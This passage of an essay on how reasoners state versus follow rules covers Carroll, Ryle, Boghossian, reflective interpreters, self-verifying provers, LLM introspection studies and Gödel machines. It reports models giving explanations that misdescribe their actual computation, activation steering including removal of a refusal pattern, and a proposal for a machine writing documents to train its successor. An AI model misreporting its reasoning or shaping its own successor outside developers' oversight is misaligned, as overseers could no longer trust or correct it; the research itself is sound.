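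Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, since agents with that policy do better on average. Someone who thinks a decision should be judged by what it can still change will see it as a reason to reject the theory. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the choice or the policy it belongs to, and showing that an agent would keep its own theory does not settle the disagreement. An updateless agent approves of its own policy largely because the theory tells it to follow the policy it would have approved of, so it would approve whether or not the theory was right.

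David Lewis held that a trustworthy method of forming beliefs must recommend itself, but he also defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. These positions are compatible because belief and action can be treated differently. If a method of forming beliefs recommends a rival as more accurate, then by its own standard the rival is better. But an agent that follows causal decision theory and rewrites itself may only be responding to an incentive. Similarly, accepting a million dollars to come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would not cast doubt on arithmetic.

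On the defenders' view, a machine that applies its theory to itself can reason correctly and still conclude that it should stop reasoning that way, ideally before anyone copies its code. The theory would then be a true account of rational choice even though it poorly described what the machine did afterwards. Opponents would call the theory incomplete because the machine's later behaviour would depend on when it first had the chance to change. They would want the machine to start with a theory it has no reason to abandon, but no version yet has that stability under realistic limits on computation.

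Designers might not have to settle the dispute. Soares and Fallenstein observe that under causal decision theory, it is rational to give in to some forms of blackmail, but also to build agents that refuse. A designer chooses a machine's code before any predictor can copy it, so even a designer who accepts causal decision theory has a reason to build a machine that does not follow the theory.

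## Why stating a rule is not the same as following it

A machine that has worked out how it ought to reason still has to start reasoning that way. Writing the conclusion down, or even accepting it as true, is not enough. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed why in a short dialogue of 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to consider a small piece of Euclid:

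- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C in his notebook. But someone might accept A, B and C and still not see that they lead to Z, so Achilles has to add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and asks for E. Months later they have written a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

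In an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a response to the dialogue while Carroll was alive, although philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

Every statement in Achilles' notebook is true. He fails because he keeps supplying more statements to reason from, but the Tortoise lacks the step from statements to a conclusion.

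The small reasoner, whose only inference rule is modus ponens, can use statements in place of some other rules. Instead of adopting the shortcut from "A → B" and "B → C" to "A → C", it could use the statement (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)) and apply modus ponens twice. It cannot replace modus ponens this way, because getting to B from the corresponding statement, A → ((A → B) → B), takes two uses of modus ponens. Without any rule, the reasoner could only list its axioms, so it has to follow at least one rule beyond those it has written down as statements. The reflection schema and the corresponding rule, which had such different effects on consistency, also differ in this way, since the schema supplies statements and the rule permits an inference.

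### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle built a general account of intelligence on the difference between stating a rule and following it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player can recite them all from memory but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies to the position.

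Ryle then retells Carroll's story with a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but cannot see the connection between them. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil adds this to what he knows but still cannot see the connection. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is the ability to move from some facts to others. People did this long before Aristotle wrote down any of the rules.

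Ryle argues that knowing the rules implicitly is not enough to reason well, because someone could still apply that knowledge foolishly. He also argues that an action cannot be intelligent only because intelligent thinking came before it. That thinking would need earlier thinking to make it intelligent, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody has any money, so nobody can borrow any.

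Maxims can still be useful despite these arguments. Ryle himself says that students of logic memorise formulas and later learn to recognise the arguments they fit. A general theory of reasoning could help a machine in the same way if the machine could already apply general statements to particular cases. Snowdon, in an address also called *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether the two are really different types of knowledge. But even if knowing how were a special way of knowing facts, the bad chess player would still lack it.

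### Inference without insight

If a reasoner simply takes some steps, it is hard to say how those steps differ from one thought merely setting off another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun", which regularly causes him to think "yet there is so much suffering in the world". The depressive has not inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian concludes that people infer something only if they take their premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason, which he calls the Taking Condition.

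It is hard to say what "taking" consists of. Suppose someone remembers that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. If she must also believe that these premises imply this conclusion, that belief looks like Achilles' statement C, and she needs another inference to use it.

Boghossian thinks it is circular to propose that a person takes the premises to support the conclusion just by following modus ponens. To deliberately follow the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives", a person notices that such an email has arrived and concludes that she should answer it now. Following the rule therefore involves an inference, and on this proposal every inference involves following a rule.

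Boghossian considers two ways to avoid this problem. The first is that following a rule is only a disposition to behave as it requires. He objects that the rule is supposed to explain the disposition, and that it covers infinitely many cases while a person's dispositions are finite. The second is that an unconscious mechanism applies the rule automatically. He allows that this may describe quick, automatic thinking, but not reasoning in which people can become aware of why they reach a conclusion. He ends by treating rule-following as a basic notion that nobody can analyse further.

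Wright (2012) replies that it would be better to drop the Taking Condition. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that we can understand inference without it. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) answers critics and continues to defend his view that inference is something a person does.

A proof checker has the automatic mechanism that Boghossian sets aside. Even if it doesn't infer anything in his sense, it still produces conclusions, and changing the mechanism will change which ones. A more sophisticated machine could also examine its conclusions before accepting them, but it would need some rule for doing this, and at some point it would have to apply a rule automatically.

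Boghossian considered the separate question of whether a reasoner is entitled to conclusions reached this way in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a 2003 symposium with Williamson. Suppose a music lover believes that today is the 20th, and that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. If her right to conclude that Argerich is playing depended on knowing that modus ponens is valid, she would have to apply that knowledge to this case by reasoning that every inference of this form is valid and this one has the form, so it is valid, which itself uses modus ponens.

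Reliability alone is not enough to justify an inference either. By Fermat's last theorem, if x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ. Someone who had never heard of the theorem, but always inferred the second half of that sentence from the first, would never go wrong, yet she would have no justification for her conclusion. So Boghossian argued that the most basic inferences must be "blind but blameless", meaning that people may make them without being able to show that they are valid, but something must distinguish them from inferences that just happen to be reliable.

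He suggested that someone unwilling to use modus ponens would not even have the concept "if". People who use it could hardly be at fault for reasoning in a way they had to adopt before they could think about the question. But bad inferences can be built into concepts too. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Together, these rules let anyone infer any statement from any other.

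Boghossian replied that nobody could really follow the rules for "tonk", and that other troublesome concepts are defective because they commit their users to a theory. He invented the concept "aqua", a supposed substance that makes up water and is made of H₂O. Anyone who uses the word according to its rules must believe that aqua exists, but a good concept would leave open whether it does.

Williamson challenged this account of what it takes to have a concept in his reply in the same symposium. By 2012 Boghossian had come to doubt it himself, because he thought the meaning of a word like "if" must explain how people reason with it, rather than the reverse.

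There is no agreed account of what entitles a reasoner to use its most basic rules. That entitlement cannot come from a statement that the reasoner has to apply first. A machine could also follow a bad rule as blindly as a good one.

### A description that changes what runs

A computer does not get stuck as Achilles did, because its hardware carries out an instruction without needing another instruction telling it to. But much of the text in a computer's memory is not instructions. A file containing the rules of chess makes a computer play chess only if some program reads the file and acts on it. An interpreter is a program that does this for the text of other programs.

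Brian Cantwell Smith requires a program's description of itself to be causally linked to the running program in both directions, so that a change in either one changes the other. This requirement is meant to exclude a description that sits in a file and has no effect on the program. Smith compares an unconnected description to a drunk who goes on about the evils of drink without realising that the story applies to him.

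Debuggers, the tools programmers use to pause a program and inspect it, already come close. The values they display are accurate because they read them from the same records the computer uses to run the program. If the programmer edits a record, the program continues from the edited version.

Smith's language 3-Lisp gives programs this ability over themselves. An interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another copy runs that interpreter, and so on upwards without end. A program can contain reflective procedures, which run one level up, as if they were part of the interpreter. Such a procedure receives descriptions of its inputs, what each name currently stands for, and what remains to be done with its result.

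Suppose a program has to add 11 to the result of a reflective procedure and report the total. The procedure receives a description of these remaining steps. One procedure Smith defines passes the number 3 to them, so the program reports 14. Another, called "quit", does not use the description, so the addition never happens. In most languages, programmers can stop a calculation like this only if the designers have provided a command for it, but in 3-Lisp they can write the command themselves, and even define "if".

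The tower of interpreters looks like Carroll's regress, since each interpreter needs another to run it. It is harmless in practice because a program can only have interfered with a finite number of levels. Every level above those is an identical copy of the standard interpreter, so one ordinary program, running on the hardware in the usual way, can do the work of all of them. Smith reports that this program takes about 50 lines and is only moderately more complicated than the interpreter. *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) later described such a tower without using reflection.

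Later work tries to make even the supporting program replaceable. *Climbing Up the Semantic Tower* (Rideau, 2026) sets out a way to change the implementation underneath a running computation, though something still has to run the new implementation. The change relies on safe points, where one can describe the computation's state in more abstract terms than those in which it runs.

### Theorem provers that extend themselves

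If a machine's stated rules control how it reasons, a bad change to those rules takes effect as easily as a good one. Designers of theorem provers therefore wanted a prover to show that a new procedure was correct before using it.

Harrison traces the idea to Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, described in 1980. FOL could reason in several theories, one of which, META, was about FOL's own formulas and proofs. If FOL proved in META that a statement was provable, it could then assert the statement itself. Users could also attach program code to a symbol, so that FOL would calculate an answer instead of deducing it. FOL did not check this code, so a user could attach code to the plus sign that returned 1 for 1 + 1.

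In 1981 Robert Boyer and J Moore added a check to their prover, NQTHM. A user could write a function that simplified formulas, and NQTHM would try to prove that the simplified formula had the same value as the original for all values of its variables. If it succeeded, it installed a compiled version of the function. One of the first such functions cancelled terms that appeared on both sides of an equation, and its correctness proof took one of the two researchers only a day.

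The small reasoner could adopt its shortcut in much the same way:

1. **Represent the rule.** The reasoner already codes statements as numbers. It defines a function that takes the codes for "A → B" and "B → C" and returns the code for "A → C". Given any other pair, the function reports an error.
2. **Prove it correct.** The reasoner proves that if the two inputs have proofs, so does the output. The proof relies on the five-line expansion, so each use of the shortcut saves four lines.
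3. **Install it.** The program that checks the reasoner's proofs gets a new clause, which accepts a line if the function produces it from two earlier lines.

After the second step, the reasoner has proved that the shortcut is harmless, but its checker still rejects any proof that uses it. The theorem is just another statement, like the entries in Achilles' notebook. The third step is to change the checker's program so that it accepts the shortcut, and no theorem of Peano arithmetic can make that change. Joining a chain of 100 implications into one then takes 99 lines instead of 495. The faulty rule that runs modus ponens backwards would fail at the second step, because the reasoner could not prove it harmless.

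Installing the code is a separate risk, because the proof is about a function described in logic, while the computer runs compiled code. Whole numbers in NQTHM's logic had no upper limit, but in the programming language Boyer and Moore used, a number that grew too large would silently wrap round to a wrong value, so they wrote an addition function that would stop with an error instead. Harrison likens adding code to a working prover to repairing a ship's hull at sea. In 1995 he found that no existing system's installed code had been fully proved to match the verified function. Davis and Myreen's later work on Milawa was meant to close gaps of this kind.

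Harrison mainly objects that provers rarely need to do any of this. He favours a design from the 1970s called LCF, in which users can write any program to search for proofs, but only a few primitive rules can create a theorem. A user who wanted the shortcut would write a program that produced the five lines each time. Nobody would have to prove the program correct, because a mistake in it could make a proof fail but could never produce a false theorem.

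The LCF approach is slower. To measure how much, Harrison chose a method of checking logical formulas that he expected to suit LCF badly, and his LCF version ran about 40 times slower than a direct one. He considered this tolerable because finding a proof usually takes far more computing than writing it out, and the people using provers spent most of their time thinking. He also knew of only one major practical prover that had used reflection, and that prover had not used it much.

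This argument is convincing for the shortcut, which saves only a constant factor. The point about thinking time is weaker now that AI systems write proofs, since a factor of 40 matters more when human thinking is not the slowest step. Some theorems also have full proofs that are too long for anyone to write out, though Harrison observed that nobody had yet met one in practice. Like any design with a fixed top level, LCF offers no way to revise its primitive rules.

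### A proof with every change

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes combining the two traditions, so that a program could change its own interpreter, as in 3-Lisp, but only with a proof. Amin explains that researchers had mostly moved away from reflective languages because nobody could prove much about programs written in them. If one part of a program can inspect how another part is written, even replacing 1 + 1 with 2 might change what the program does.

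The proposal has three components: the system to be changed, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that checks them. The proposer could be a person, a search program or a language model. It does not have to be trustworthy, because each suggestion must come with evidence that the gate can check mechanically. Amin argues that this has become practical because proof checkers now work on large projects and language models can write both the changes and the proofs.

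Amin's example is a tower of interpreters whose gate requires a proof verified in Lean, a proof checker. In Lisp, the first item in a list is normally an operation and the others are its inputs, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. One proposed change makes a number in first position mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this because the proposer can prove that it preserves the results of existing programs. Another would double every numerical result, making (+ 1 2) give 6. No such proof exists, so the gate rejects it.

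Löb's theorem is no obstacle here because, as with Milawa's upgrades, the proof only compares the new version with the old one. But this means the gate would also reject corrections. If the old interpreter calculated 7 × 8 as 54, fixing the error would change the result of an existing program.

Designers could choose a different test, such as agreement with a written specification. In Amin's tower, a program can also change the test at one level if the change passes the gate at the level above. The program that checks the proofs is outside the tower, and people have to trust it. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can work.

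### Rules in a file and rules in a network

Suppose two machines sometimes run modus ponens backwards, and both learn a general theory of reasoning that forbids this in proofs. The first machine keeps its inference rules in a file, which an interpreter reads before every step. The machine can compare the file with the theory, find the faulty rule and delete it. Its next proof will not use the rule, because the interpreter will no longer read it.

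The second machine is a neural network trained on text. It may be able to explain why the backwards rule is invalid and give good examples. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, produce both its explanations and its inferences, but no interpreter applies the explanations to the inferences. Learning to state the rule might improve the network's reasoning, or it might change little besides its statements about reasoning, and the meaning of the statement does not determine which will happen.

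The network's account of its own reasoning has neither half of the link Smith described. The account is another output, and nothing in the network's design guarantees that it matches the process that produced an earlier answer. Giving a better account also doesn't change the network's weights.

A file of the network's weights is an exact record of what runs, and editing it changes how the network behaves, but it does not state any rules. Smith said that a debugger's records describe a program in "a rather inelegant language", and weights are much harder to read. The network therefore has statements of rules that it cannot install. It could edit its weights, but without information about which edit would remove a rule.

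There are partial substitutes for editing a network's inference rules directly. A language model's next words depend on the text in front of it, so a reminder to avoid the backwards rule can change its answer. The reminder works only to the extent that the model can already apply it, and it has no effect once it is removed from the text. For a lasting change, engineers can train the network on examples of good reasoning, but they then have to test what the training did. In a coding agent, the program around the network is editable text, but the network itself is not. Such an agent could install a proof checker in the program to reject every backwards inference, but the network would still propose them.

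## What language models know of their own reasoning and whether they act on it

Researchers can measure how often a neural network describes its own reasoning accurately, and how often it follows the rules it can state. They check a description by comparing it with what happens inside the network, or with a habit they have trained into it. To check whether the network follows a rule, they have it work out what the rule requires, then let it choose and see whether its choice complies.

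### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a check of this kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached some of its answers. They broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others, and tested their findings by suppressing some features.

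When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95 using two parallel processes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and worked like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how people usually explain addition. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from human explanations, but had learned to add in a different way. If a machine relied on such an account to check its rules, it would not examine the method it actually uses.

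This is one kind of problem in one model, and the researchers estimated that the tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A language model's written reasoning can shape its decision and still be a poor record of when it made that decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the model stated its choice at an identifiable point in the text, and in all but one of these the choice had already settled, usually several hundred words earlier. The text still affected the model's choices. When the researchers swapped in reasoning from a different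 decision, its moves followed the replacement.

### Describing trained habits

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to have the habits they asked about, so they did not have to trace the network. They trained GPT-4o on examples of economic choices that always favoured the riskier option. The examples never described this pattern, but afterwards the model described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure. The reports were worse on hidden triggers. Some models could report that they behaved differently under some special condition, but they usually could not state the condition.

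These reports are accurate, but it isn't clear that the models produced them by introspection. Training a model to choose risky options may also make it more likely to use words like "bold" in many contexts, including self-descriptions. A 2025 experiment by Binder and colleagues gives better evidence that models have private access to facts about themselves. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the first one's actual answers to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, but only on simple tasks.

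*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett and colleagues, is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether models can report their own decision rules. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices about flats, loans and holidays by giving each attribute a randomly chosen weight. For example, natural light might count twice as much as quiet surroundings. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately, and practice at reporting made them more accurate, even about decisions that the practice had not covered. This is encouraging for the prospect of a machine that knows its own rules, but a weighted list is a very simple rule, and the researchers could mark the practice answers only because they had chosen the weights.

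### Planted concepts

Another type of experiment changes the network while it is running. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave a Claude model a passage in capital letters and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Subtracting the activations for an ordinary passage left a pattern that represented "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that someone might plant a thought by adding such a pattern to its activations, added this one during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed a planted thought.

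When Lindsey planted a concept in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at a suitable strength and depth in the network, the models noticed and named it about 20% of the time. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that the production models never falsely reported a planted concept in 100 trials with nothing planted. The models sometimes reported the concept before it had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

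Later work found that models can detect planted concepts better than their ordinary answers suggest. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 500 concepts in Google's language model Gemma 3 27B. When they removed the internal pattern that training had created for refusing certain requests, the model detected 63.8% of the concepts instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Separately, adding a small set of trained numbers to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, even for concepts left out of the training.

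The same study found no such ability in the model before its final stages of training. That earlier version reported a planted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted. In another open model, OLMo, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Changing a model's prompt can affect its reports about its own states as much as changing the network does. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested whether it could detect them. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Without the document, the model denied that a concept had been planted, although signals inside the network showed that it had registered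 one. A model's denial that it can observe its own states is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

Sceptics have argued that planting a pattern may simply push a model towards answering "yes", and some yes-or-no tests do have this fault. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the model which of ten positions in a text someone tampered with, since a tendency to say yes doesn't help it choose between them. Another objection is that models may detect only that something is unusual. Ferrara reports that they are far more reliable at noticing a change than at identifying it, and Macar and colleagues traced the two abilities to largely separate parts of the network.

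To revise its rules, a machine would have to identify the step that went wrong, not just detect that something had. That step would usually be an ordinary part of its reasoning. A planted concept stands out because it doesn't fit the conversation, but the last-digit table that Claude used for its sum did fit, and Claude left it out of its account.

### Pressing the wrong button

A model that knows what a rule requires may still not do it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap with a gambling game called a multi-armed bandit. The model is told it is in a room with buttons of different colours. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. At each press, it must choose between the best button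 it has found and others that might be better.

A standard method, upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score(a) = average reward from a + α × √(log t / N(a))

Here t is the current step, N(a) is how often the player has pressed button a, and α sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose α is 1 and t is 20, so that log t is about 3. A button pressed 12 times with an average reward of 0.8 scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A button pressed 3 times with an average of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so UCB presses the second button, because its average is still uncertain. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB tries every button once before repeating any.

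Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 steps each. They counted its working as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. By this test, the working was correct in 87% of steps according to the paper's main text, or 89% according to its appendix.

The model's choices were much worse than its working. When its working was correct, it made the best choice only about 24% of the time (about 22% of all steps). About 64% of the time (58% of all steps), it made the "greedy" choice, pressing the highest-scoring button it had already tried even though an untried one scored higher. In a sample answer from the 2025 preprint by Schmied and colleagues, the model works out that the untried buttons have infinite scores and then presses green again. Firmer instructions,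 including a reminder that an infinite score beats any other, made little difference.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning and choices that earned high rewards. They trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and both generally came closer to perfect play. The share of buttons the smaller one tried also rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%.

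Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the scores. The trained models explored more, as someone following UCB would, but that doesn't show that they had begun to act on scores they calculated.

Copying worked better than either instructions or rewards. The researchers trained a model to imitate 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, and it did about as well as UCB, even when the recordings contained only the button presses, not the calculations. The model learned to play well from examples that stated no rule, unlike Ryle's bad chess player, who could recite maxims but not apply them.

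### Knowledge that does not reach the choice

Similar gaps appear outside bandit games. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models a log of rewards from a source that might have started reporting the opposite of every result. One independently checked result in the log was enough to determine whether it had. Large Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models almost always recognised when the source had reversed its reports.

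In a separate prompt, Nik Khah also asked the models which of two new options gave a point. If the source was lying, the right answer was the option it had reported as losing. In logs where the models had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models chose the right option only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 37% to 44% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models were mostly following the liar's reports.

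These models had to answer with a single letter, without writing any reasoning. They also could not see their verdict on the source when they chose, because it was in a different prompt. Gemma's failure is harder to excuse because it had just written its scores down when it pressed the wrong button.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for knowledge that a model never expressed. They gave 400 medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate hazardous from harmless cases using the network's activations. Its AUROC was 98.2%, meaning that if it were given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, it would rank the hazardous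 one higher 98.2% of the time.

Basu and colleagues treat the difference between these figures as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour. That overstates the result, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, not what share of hazards it detects. Doctors also wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages, including 12 hazards. A probe that learned only to tell the doctors' cases from the real messages would have an AUROC of about 83%. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from recognising the source of a case rather than a medical hazard.

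Basu and colleagues tried to use the internal signal to make this network flag more hazards, adjusting its activity in three ways. The best method made it flag 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 it had previously caught. Another method found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the 20 strongest changed none of the answers. People may be able to read information from a network that it does not use to choose its answer.

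Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap more directly in their grid, where the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and its past moves to estimate the value it assigned to each position. They defined the gap as the value the model lost by not making the best move given those estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

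The probes located the agent less precisely after the reasoning than before, so reasoning didn't give the model a clearer idea of its situation. Instead, it seems to have brought the model's moves closer to what the model already valued. That conclusion depends on a weak estimate of those values, which predicted the model's moves in new situations only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure, but they give three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then chose to walk into it.

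### Why models fail to use what they know

A model might fail to act on a rule for three reasons. It might lack the skill to apply the rule, it might have the skill and the necessary facts but fail to recall them when choosing, or it might have the facts and the rule in front of it and still not follow the rule. Gemma's behaviour in the bandit game best fits the third explanation, because it had written out the scores and picking the largest takes little skill. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as UCB.

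In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (October 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman separated these explanations more carefully. They tested seventeen fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons first. In one experiment, they gave each system four rules in order and told it to apply the first whose condition held. A log of past events contained the facts needed to decide.

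A fast system called JEV answered almost every question about the facts in the log correctly. When given only a list of those facts, it also applied the rules correctly every time. But when it had to work from the log, it chose the right action only 79% of the time. In half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the others, it responded to a fact that was true but irrelevant.

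JEV's accuracy rose to 97% when the researchers added its own answers about the facts to the log. It could already state the facts and apply the rules, but it had been failing to bring the facts together when it made a choice. Adding statements to the log therefore helped JEV, whereas Achilles gained nothing by writing more of them in his notebook.

Other systems failed for different reasons. Clef made mistakes even with a plain list of facts, so it partly lacked the skill. Removing irrelevant facts from the log also raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. In household tasks, JEV gained only about 5 points from a list of relevant facts, but 16 from being told its next sub-goal, such as fetching an object. It could not always work out the sub-goal itself, and sometimes it stated the right one when asked but didn't pursue it. In customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues edited a record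 so that the policy required a different action. Four strong systems read the change correctly every time but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

An ordinary program can sometimes supply the missing connection. When Li and colleagues used a few lines of code to apply the rules to the systems' answers about the facts, accuracy was between 96% and 100% for the systems they tried. This works only when someone can write the rule down exactly.

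### Stronger models

Across 19,663 situations from games, customer service, web browsing and coding, Li and colleagues found that more accurate systems less often made errors after reading every tested fact correctly. Such errors still made up a larger share of these systems' mistakes, because their other errors fell by a larger proportion.

| System | Correct actions | Share of errors made with all facts right | Error rate when all facts were right |
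|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 63% | 49% | 31% |
| JEV | 76% | 73% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81% | 81% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 | 88% | 85% | 11% |

Stronger systems make fewer bad choices, but they misread situations so rarely that bad choices still account for most of their remaining errors. Some of GPT-6.1's apparent errors were not errors. The researchers checked its choices in three simulated worlds by working out what would happen next. Of the choices they had marked wrong where GPT-6.1 had the facts right, between 34% and 96% were as good as any other, depending on the world. In customer service, it often checked with the customer when the answer key listed immediate action, which may be a reasonable difference in judgement.

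In the test with four ordered rules, GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time when given the log and every time when given a list of facts. Most of its errors came from misreading the log, and adding its own answers did not help. JEV's main problem was failing to combine known facts, which GPT-6.1 rarely did.

The evidence therefore suggests that the gap is smaller in stronger models and that reasoning before acting helps. But GPT-6.1 is the only leading model of 2026 in these experiments, which did not include the newer GPT-6.2. Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, so current systems might no longer press green. The tests also used short tasks with rules supplied to the model. None required a model to adopt a new rule of inference and keep using it across subjects.

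### Training on descriptions of behaviour

Training a model on a description of a rule can change what the model does. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on text about invented chatbots. The text might state that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, without giving any examples. When the researchers later had the model reply as Pangolin, it could answer in German even though the prompt didn't mention the language. This worked only if the training text described the chatbot's behavior in many different ways, and it worked better in larger models.

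*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, is the best recent experiment of this kind that bears on a model's general conduct. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then asked the models to choose what an AI system should do. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened both effects but did not remove them.

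A machine might use this to act on a general theory of reasoning. It could write many documents about a reasoner that follows the theory, and developers could train its successor on them. For the earlier example network that sometimes runs modus ponens backwards, the documents would describe an AI system that notices this mistake and avoids it.

The connection between the descriptions a model is trained on and its behaviour is much looser than the one between a program and its interpreter. Tice and colleagues changed which option a model tended to choose in short scenarios, which is easier than changing how it draws conclusions in every subject. Their models were also small by current standards. Training does not test whether a description is correct, since documents about bad behaviour had an effect too. An agent that edits its own code can at least see which line it has changed. If the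 successor were trained on descriptions, the developers would have to test it to find out whether it had learned to avoid the backwards rule or only to describe itself as avoiding it.

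## Machines that rewrite themselves, by proof and by trial

A machine that can edit its own program has to decide which edits to make. One approach is to make a change only after proving that it will be beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a complete design based on this principle. A Gödel machine has a full description of itself, reasons about that description with explicit rules, and may rewrite any of its software, including those rules.

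### From axioms to a rewrite

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher reasons in a formal system whose axioms cover:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the contents of memory.
- **Rewards and costs:** which inputs count as rewards, and what computing and acting cost.
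- **Environment:** whatever the designers know about how the world responds, which may be only that it follows some computable probability distribution.
- **Mathematics:** the usual axioms for arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols.
- **The program:** the full text of the initial software, including the searcher.
- **Utility:** what the machine should maximise, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

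The software can contain its own description for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

Trying every proof in order of length would take far too long, so the searcher runs short programs that write proofs. Each program has a starting probability P, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10, which is the first phase to run a program with a probability of 1/1,024. A short program can therefore produce a very long proof fairly early.

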